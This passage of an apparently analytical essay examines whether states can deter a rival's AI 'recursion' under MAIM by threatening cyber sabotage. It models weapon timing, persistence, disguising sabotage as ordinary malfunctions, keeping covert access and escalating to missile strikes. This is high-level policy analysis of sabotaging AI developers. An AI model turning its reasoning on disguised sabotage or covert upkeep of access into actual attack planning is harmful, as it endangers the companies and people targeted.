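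Hall and Rowe suggest using a reusable weapon against an organisation that is developing something the attacker wants to prevent. The weapon would disable equipment in a way that looks like an ordinary malfunction, so that the victim doesn't look for an attacker. Machines in an AI project fail all the time, which would help hide the sabotage, but developers now handle these failures so well that each one delays them by only minutes. To delay the project by months, a saboteur would have to cause so many failures that they no longer looked ordinary.

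Hall and Rowe conclude that reusing a cyber weapon is possible but will always be difficult. They note that armed forces need reliable weapons and can't count on a victim's negligence, and that a well-hidden attack may have little strategic effect.

### Guessed numbers

Axelrod (2014), in *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack*, called the model "a small step". Its biggest practical weakness is that nobody knows what numbers to put in. He and Iliev discuss Stuxnet, the Saudi Aramco attack and Chinese espionage without estimating persistence or stealth for any of them. They suggest that China may have spied constantly because it expected its tools to expire soon, or because it expected some victims not to notice. Since persistence favors waiting, stealth favors early use, and neither is known, the model can explain almost any timing after the event.

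Their benchmark for persistence also looks too high. They cite a study in which other people rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of flaws in Chrome and Firefox over three years, and conclude that persistence for such flaws would be close to 1. Herr and his colleagues later found much higher rediscovery rates for the same browsers, and about a fifth of RAND's exploits died in their first year. A whole weapon would have even lower persistence, because it also needs access and a payload that fits.

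The stakes are hard to measure too. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin argue that the concept is poorly defined and that politicians in a polarised country may treat every situation as high stakes. Even Hall, in summarising the model, mistakes the stakes for the risk of losing the weapon. Paulson and Griffin also say the model ignores losses, such as the diplomatic harm to the United States after Germany discovered the bugging of Angela Merkel's phone. This criticism is only partly fair, because Axelrod and Iliev say *G*(*T*) should include losses, though their equation doesn't allow for harm that continues for years.

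### Stakes that rise

Axelrod and Iliev also assume that each period's stakes are independent of the last. They acknowledge that this may be wrong over short intervals. Paulson and Griffin think it is wrong in general, because tomorrow's stakes depend on today's.

In their variant, the possible gain follows a random walk, rising or falling by a fixed amount each period. They simulated 10,000 walks of ten periods, with persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.2, and recorded the best moment to strike in each. The best moment was typically the last period when the gain moved by 5 each time, and usually around the first when it moved by 50. They conclude that an early strike is better when future gains are very uncertain.

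These results are a weak guide to action. Paulson and Griffin picked the best moment after seeing the whole walk, which no real decision-maker can do. Their equation also applies persistence only to the gain at the moment of the strike, although a weapon that has stopped working can't produce later gains or losses.

In the version closest to AI, the stakes tend to rise. Paulson and Griffin used this version for the rare-earths case, with an 80 per cent chance that the stakes would go up a step each period. About half the time, it was best to wait until the last possible moment to use the weapon.

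The stakes in an AI race should grow as a project approaches a recursion, then collapse once it has a finished model that sabotage can't undo. Because the stakes follow this path rather than varying randomly like rolls of a die, a state has good reason to expect next year's stakes to be higher than this year's, even if it doesn't know exactly where it is on the path.

For a weapon that works once, waiting another year is worthwhile if the stakes will grow by a factor of more than 1/(*wP*). If the discount factor (*w*) and persistence (*P*) are both 0.9, growth of 23 per cent is enough. For the two four-exploit chains, the stakes must roughly double in one case and grow about sixfold in the other, as worked out earlier. As long as the stakes grow faster than the required rate, the state does better by waiting each year, so it holds the weapon until just before the threshold.

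But the project may tighten its security just as the stakes rise. Suppose the stakes will double in the final year, while persistence over that year will fall from 0.56 to 0.18. Waiting is worth only 0.9 × 0.18 × 2, or about a third as much as striking now. A state that sees the new security measures coming should therefore strike before they take effect, when its rival has not yet crossed the threshold.

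### A target that reacts

In the original model, the target may happen to fix the flaw, but it doesn't respond to the attacker's plans. Axelrod and Iliev recognised that a model in which both sides make strategic choices would be better, and others have built several.

Schramm, Alderson and colleagues (2012), in *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace*, studied two players who search for the same flaw. A player who finds it can make a more damaging weapon by waiting, but the opponent may find and fix the flaw in the meantime. In one example, the damage grows steadily and the best time to attack is after five periods. A player delayed for other reasons, such as slow approval by superiors, soon falls behind an otherwise equal opponent. After nine periods of enforced delay, the player can't make up the disadvantage by being better at finding flaws.

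In their game, the payoff rises because the attacker improves the weapon, not because the target becomes more dangerous. They also assume that each player knows at once when the other has found the flaw, which seems unrealistic for secret programmes.

*A Two-Period Game Theoretic Model of Zero-Day Attacks with Stockpiling* (2020) adds a defender who chooses how hard to defend in each of two periods. The attacker stores exploits only if making one now costs no more than the later cost multiplied by the discount factor and by the share of its value that a stored exploit keeps. If that share is 0.56 and the discount factor is 0.9, storing an exploit makes sense only if a new one will cost about twice as much next year. AI is probably making new exploits cheaper, so storage looks like a bad investment by this test. However, a state might still store some because it could need them immediately,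 which a model with two long periods can't show.

*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models a game in which two players act many times without knowing what flaws the other has found. A victim who detects an attack may copy the exploit and use it against the attacker or somebody else (a "ricochet"). A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. Under these rules, instead of attacking as soon as possible, a player sometimes does better by disclosing the flaw, patching its own systems for two rounds and then attacking an opponent who hasn't finished patching. If both sides can copy exploits and patch quickly enough, neither may gain from attacking.

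A state whose AI projects run on the same chips and software as its rival's risks a ricochet, so it would want to protect its own data centres before striking. Bao and colleagues assume that a player can't patch secretly, but an AI company can quietly fix its own copy of a program, so a saboteur might be able to protect itself without warning the target. However, the state would have to tell staff at its AI companies to make the change, and a rival spying on those companies might then find the flaw.

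## What unreliability does to a threat made in advance

A threat of sabotage is meant to change what a rival does beforehand, so that the sabotage never has to be carried out. Its effect depends on how likely the rival thinks sabotage is and how much it would lose. A developer with little to lose may go ahead even if it thinks sabotage is 90% likely, but a 20% chance may persuade it to choose a safer method if one is available that is almost as good. An unreliable cyber weapon can therefore support the modest claims people make for MAIM, but not the claim that nobody would dare to attempt a recursion.

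### How likely sabotage has to be

Suppose a developer gains *G* if its project succeeds and loses *C* if a rival sabotages it. If it stops, it gains and loses nothing. Let *p* be the chance of sabotage as the developer sees it. On average, going ahead is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pC*, and the threat deters the developer only if this is less than zero. Rearranging gives the condition:

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *C*)

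If *C* is a tenth of *G*, the developer stops only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 91 per cent. If *C* equals *G*, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

The condition quantifies an objection to MAIM raised by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that stopping has "essentially the same costs" as being sabotaged. If so, *C* is small and the required chance of sabotage is close to 100 per cent. Mueller makes a similar point about attackers in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where he writes that even a tiny chance of success can make an attack worthwhile if it costs almost nothing to attempt.

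Under the earlier estimates, a state has a 34 per cent chance of noticing the crossing in time and sabotaging the project effectively, or 19 per cent if its accesses fail together. For those odds to deter a rival, *C* would have to be about twice *G* in the first case and more than four times *G* in the second.

The rival's own estimate may be quite different. A weapon can deter the rival only if the rival knows about it and fears it, whether or not it works. The rival also has to consider whether the saboteur would give the order. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it, and that in a crisis someone may not have heard of it.

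The condition is harder to meet if sabotage only delays the project. Suppose sabotage costs the developer a tenth of *G*, but the developer still expects to get a fifth of *G* in the end. The developer would then do better to continue than to stop even if sabotage were certain, so no value of *p* would deter it. MIRI similarly argues that a threat of denial may be too weak unless it nearly guarantees failure, and that merely delaying a bid for world dominance seems insufficient.

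MIRI also says a threat might work better than the averages suggest because leaders often dislike risk. If a sabotaged project would cost half of *G*, the required chance is 67 per cent, but it falls to 50 per cent for a leader who counts losses double. But fear or ambition could just as easily make a leader accept more risk than usual.

Stopping also usually has some value to the rival, positive or negative. If the rival's best alternative is worth *A*, the condition becomes *p* > (*G* − *A*)/(*G* + *C*). The rival is easier to deter if it has a good alternative, such as a share in the benefits of a joint project, and harder to deter if it expects to be dominated once it stops, which makes *A* negative. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because it thought the status quo was even worse.

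### Proving that the weapon works

A state could raise the rival's estimate of the sabotage's chance of success by showing that its weapon works. But if it reveals which systems it has reached, the rival can cut off its access. By contrast, a government can parade a missile every year and still be able to fire it.

Martin Libicki of RAND argues in *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities* (Libicki, 2013) that deterrence requires others to have at least a good idea of what the United States could do to them, and that cyber capabilities are hard to demonstrate. According to ClearanceJobs (2013), a news site for people with US security clearances, the report says that brandishing a capability should declare that it exists, suggest that the state might use it in particular circumstances, and indicate that using it would really hurt. The most obvious method is to break into the rival's system, leave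 a "calling card" and hope that somebody passes it on to the rival's leaders.

A calling card proves that the state got in, but not that the payload fits or that the damage would cause enough delay. It also reveals the intrusion to the rival's staff. Under the earlier assumptions, a state that gives up one of three independent accesses in this way lowers its chance of success from 49 to 42 per cent until it replaces that access. If the calling card prompts a search that closes all three, the chance drops to zero.

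A state might frighten its rival without giving up any access to the rival's systems. Al Jundi's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, a summary of Libicki's report, notes that merely suggesting an attack has corrupted some data can undermine the target's trust in that data. Delaney suggests that China could claim to have planted hidden code in American training runs, whether or not it had, and so make the US reluctant to use its own models for sensitive work. Such a bluff takes little effort, so a sensible rival would discount it.

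The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, writing mainly about nuclear crises, call the underlying difficulty the cyber commitment problem. A state that has secretly hacked its enemy's nuclear command system knows that it would do better in a war than the enemy thinks. It can't say so, because the enemy would fix the system. The enemy therefore stands firm when it might have backed down, which makes war more likely. Similarly, a rival that doesn't know about a hidden weapon against its AI project could start a recursion that it would otherwise have avoided.

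Revealing a capability is sometimes better than keeping it secret. Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a secret military capability if the rival can't easily counter it and if the state has other ways of doing the same job. A weapon against an AI company meets the first condition poorly, since the company may be able to cut off the state's access within days. AI has made the second condition easier to meet for exploits, because a state that can write a new one in a week can quickly replace one it reveals to prove its skill. Access takes much longer to replace, so the state should keep that secret.

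A state could also demonstrate its skill on some other target, such as a power grid or an oil company. An AI developer would learn little about its own network from such an attack, and might reasonably think its defences were better than the target's.

### Promising not to strike

The threat "if you start a recursion, we will sabotage it" also implies a promise: "if you don't, we won't". Without that promise, the rival gains nothing by complying. In "Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't", Reid Pauly calls this difficulty the assurance dilemma.

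If *C* equals *G* and a developer that stops still has a 20 per cent chance of being sabotaged and losing *C*, stopping is worth −0.2*G* instead of zero. The chance of sabotage needed to deter the developer then rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

The promise is harder to keep when the weapon is losing its value. The chain of four exploits whose death rate had tripled had an 18 per cent chance of lasting a year, so an owner that keeps the promise that long and does no upkeep will probably have no weapon left. In the timing model, such an owner may do better to strike early, particularly if it expects the target's security to tighten. A rival that understands this has reason to doubt the promise even when the owner means it.

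Upkeep would keep the threat usable, but it could alarm the rival in a way that a missile in its silo does not. To keep three accesses open, the state would have to break into the rival's network about six times a year, even while the rival was complying with its demands. Whenever the rival caught an intruder, it would have to guess whether the intruder was spying, maintaining a weapon or starting an attack.

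An unclear threshold also weakens the promise, because a rival can't be sure it has stayed within the threshold. The ambiguity may still make the rival more careful.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI progress. He admits there is too little trust for pledges to solve the problem alone. Pledges would also be hard to verify, because nobody can inspect a rival's cyber command to confirm that it has no access to their systems. Mueller thinks rewards work best when the benefits continue for as long as both sides behave well. A compliant state that kept receiving shared technology, for example, would have some evidence of the other side's intentions, and the other side would have something to lose by striking.

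### Would the saboteur give the order?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state can't credibly threaten sabotage unless it is confident the sabotage would succeed. Nuclear retaliation deters because it is very likely both to happen and to work. An attack on an AI project might fail, and the target might retaliate anyway. They mention that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

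We can write the saboteur's choice in the same way as the developer's. Suppose successful sabotage is worth *B* to the saboteur, and the harm it suffers from retaliation averages *K*, whether or not the attack works. The saboteur should strike only if its chance of success multiplied by *B* exceeds *K*. With a 49 per cent chance of success, *B* has to be about twice *K*. With a 28 per cent chance, it has to be 3.6 times *K*. An unreliable weapon therefore weakens the threat in two ways, because the attack is less likely to work and the saboteur is less likely to attempt it.

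If the attacker can stay hidden, *K* may be close to zero. Mueller agrees that threats of retaliation do little to deter secret attacks, but adds that attacks small enough to hide may achieve less. He also suggests that a state losing the race might accept retaliation against its own AI projects in order to destroy a rival's more valuable ones. A state that desperate could be quite willing to strike, which makes its threat more believable but also makes it less likely to keep a promise of restraint.

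Mazarr also objects that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could use it to stop the attack. If the rival thinks it can finish in time, its estimate of *p* falls, however good the saboteur's weapon is. This objection is strongest if the recursion is very fast. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give the saboteur more time but also make it less obvious when to strike.

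### What an uncertain threat can still do

Hendrycks and Khoja think even a threat that fails to stop a rival can steer the rival towards safer methods and make it spend on defences. The saboteur can also escalate if the first attack fails.

These claims need very different odds. The table uses the condition above, and all its gains and losses are assumptions.

| What the threat should make the rival do | Value of the alternative | Loss if sabotaged | Chance of sabotage the rival must expect |
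|---|---|---|---|
| Give up, with little to lose | 0 | 0.1*G* | 91% |
| Give up, with as much to lose as to gain | 0 | *G* | 50% |
| Accept a deal worth half as much as success | 0.5*G* | 0.1*G* | 45% |
| Use a safer method worth 80 per cent as much | 0.8*G* | 0.1*G* | 18% |
| Give up, because wider attacks would follow | 0 | 5*G* | 17% |

Even a state with a 19 per cent chance of successful sabotage could just about persuade its rival to use the safer method. That supports Hendrycks and Khoja, but only if the safer method is almost as good. If a recursion would make progress ten times as fast, the rival might value the safer, slower method at only 0.3*G*, and the state would need a 64 per cent chance of successful sabotage to persuade it.

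A threat of sabotage can force a rival to spend on defences however unreliable the weapon is, as long as the rival takes the threat seriously. But many AI companies would probably harden their projects anyway, so the saboteur can't attribute all of the rival's security spending to the threat.

Escalating in steps improves the saboteur's odds if each attempt has a fair chance. If three independent attempts each have a 28 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 63 per cent. But a failed attack puts the rival on guard. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance, the chance that at least one works falls to 42 per cent. The saboteur must also have enough time for three attempts.

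Early attacks can warn a rival even if they do little damage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication has failed, the rival at least learns from an attack that it has crossed a line. Delaney, in his later and more sympathetic essay, agrees that small acts of sabotage could show that China was serious and leave time to negotiate. A warning requires much less reliability than stopping a project, since the attack doesn't have to cause months of delay. But the rival could also take a failed attack as proof that it has little to fear.

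Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, and is probably more careful as a result.

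These examples show that a threat can work without a precise threshold, but not that it can work with an unreliable weapon. An attacker of the American grid would risk nuclear war, so *C* is enormous and even a small *p* is enough to deter the attack. Under MAIM, the first response is meant to be limited to the AI project, which keeps *C* low.

### Hiding the method and adding more

The easiest remedy for the disclosure problem is to threaten a result without naming a method. A state could say that it will stop any recursion without saying whether it would use a cyberattack, an agent or a missile. If one weapon stops working, the state can change its plan without admitting that anything is wrong. The rival also has to defend against all of these methods because it doesn't know which one the state would use.

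According to Mueller, a state may be more believable if it says exactly what would trigger retaliation and what form it would take. But a precise line lets the rival do anything short of it, and leaders dislike losing their freedom of choice. He notes that in the past decade both American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out specific threats. For MAIM, it seems sensible to make the threshold fairly clear but leave the method unnamed, so that the rival knows what to avoid without learning which weaknesses to fix.

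Leaving the method unnamed helps only if the state has a usable one. The chance that at least one method works rises quickly with the number of independent methods. A state could exceed the 91 per cent in the first row of the table with four methods that each work 49 per cent of the time, or eight that each work 28 per cent. Besides cyberattacks, these could include interfering with a data centre's power supply or blockading its chips, although a blockade may work too slowly to stop a recursion.

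All of the weapons depend on the state noticing that a rival has crossed the line. If it has a 70 per cent chance of recognising a recursion in time, no number of weapons can raise its overall chance of successful sabotage above 70 per cent. At that level, it could deter a rival that had as much to lose as to gain, but not one that had little to lose. Beyond a certain point, better spying raises the chance of success more than another weapon does.

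### Staying vulnerable by agreement

Another remedy is to keep the target easy to attack. The proponents of MAIM want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects. Delaney lists two measures for people who prefer MAIM to a race. Countries could choose not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that cyberattacks remained possible. They could also build data centres far from military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people.

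Mueller is sceptical that deliberate vulnerability would work for AI as it did for nuclear weapons. The superpowers stayed vulnerable to each other mainly because missile defence is very hard, not because they wanted to. The American AI industry is large, has many spare parts and belongs mostly to private companies, so leaving it open to attack would be difficult physically and politically. The vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes its attack could do enough damage.

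He also observes that a state can't maximise both protection and vulnerability. RAND's more recent proposals prioritise protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr likewise wants to hide, disperse and defend it, so that nobody could expect to get away with an attack. If the United States follows this advice, threats of cyber sabotage against it will become less reliable, as intended.

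An agreement to keep data centres vulnerable to attack could give a state confidence in its missiles without making it more confident in its cyber weapons. Inspectors can see that a data centre is above ground and has no air defences. They can't easily certify that its software still contains a flaw that a foreign agency can exploit, and the agency would not want to tell them which flaw it planned to use.

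### Falling back on missiles

A missile still works after its target installs a software patch, and its owner can display it openly. Physical attack can therefore seem like a reliable backup for the cyber threat.

A state may be much less willing to use a more reliable weapon, such as a missile, than to launch a cyberattack. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the saboteur would order a cyberattack and a 28 per cent chance that it would work. The combined chance is about 25 per cent. If a missile strike is 90 per cent likely to work but only 30 per cent likely to be ordered, the combined chance is 27 per cent. The missile adds almost nothing to the threat because the rival doubts that the saboteur would use it.

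The threat of physical attack may still deter a rival by raising *C*. If the rival thinks that a strike could start a war, and expects losses from a strike to average 20 times *G*, a 5 per cent chance of a strike is enough to deter it. MIRI expects MAIM to end up relying on this kind of punishment, and warns that punishment carries a much greater risk of uncontrolled escalation than denial.

Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker may not need to hit that many, since destroying a few large data centres might be enough to stop one recursion. But the project could move its work elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney point out. The attacker would have taken the political risk whether or not the project recovered.

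Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how states could lose the option of cyber sabotage. AI projects may be able to use so many AI systems to fix bugs that they resist even the best-resourced state hackers, and better surveillance may stop covert sabotage as well. Deterrence would then depend entirely on missiles, and they call this "a dangerously unstable situation". In their example, a state wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. To uphold its threat, the state considers firing missiles at the building, which would risk a nuclear war.

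They add that the situation could become unstable even if some countries could still carry out cyberattacks. A state with weaker hackers might see no other way to survive. The same could happen if attacks got through but did too little damage.

The events of 2026 make this warning more pressing. AI companies are hardening their networks faster than anyone is moving data centres underground, so the lower steps of the escalation ladder may fail first. A state that planned to start with a deniable disruption would then have to choose between accepting the recursion and launching an open attack. If it had relied on the cyber weapon until the last moment, it would have very little time to choose.

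### Sabotage as the penalty in a treaty

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to treaties. They argue that wary rivals won't accept limits on AI unless they can detect and stop violations, and that the threat of sabotage provides a way to do so. Unreliable cyber weapons are a problem for a treaty too, but the treaty can reduce that problem.

Inspections would make a violation easier to notice. If they raised the chance of recognising it in time from 70 to 95 per cent, the overall chance of successful sabotage would rise from 34 to 46 per cent if the accesses fail independently, or from 19 to 26 per cent if they fail together. MIRI recommends setting limits earlier and on things that outsiders can monitor, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. A state would then have more time to respond and would not need its weapon ready on one particular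 day.

A treaty can also bring benefits and other penalties. Suppose that complying is worth half of *G* to a state, that it would lose a tenth of *G* if sabotaged, and that inspectors have a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation. If a violator that is caught loses 0.4*G* to economic sanctions, the chance of sabotage needed to deter the state falls from 45 to 20 per cent. A saboteur with three independent accesses can achieve that chance, but falls just short if the accesses fail together. This assumes that the sanctions hurt the violator before its AI makes it strong enough to ignore them.

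Cyber sabotage is an awkward penalty to write into a treaty. The members can't check that it would work without learning how it works, and any of them might be the next target. To keep it ready, some members would have to break into the networks of others that were obeying the rules. Inspectors might find the intruders, and a government that discovered an intruder in its networks would have good grounds to suspect the inspectors of helping.

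Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement, and take severe economic sanctions as a baseline. States can announce sanctions and cuts to the chip supply in detail without making them useless, but both are slow. A treaty that relied on them would have to set its limits far enough short of a recursion for them to work, and treat cyber sabotage as something that might gain time. If its members set the limit at the recursion itself, they would have little time for anything except sabotage or missiles.
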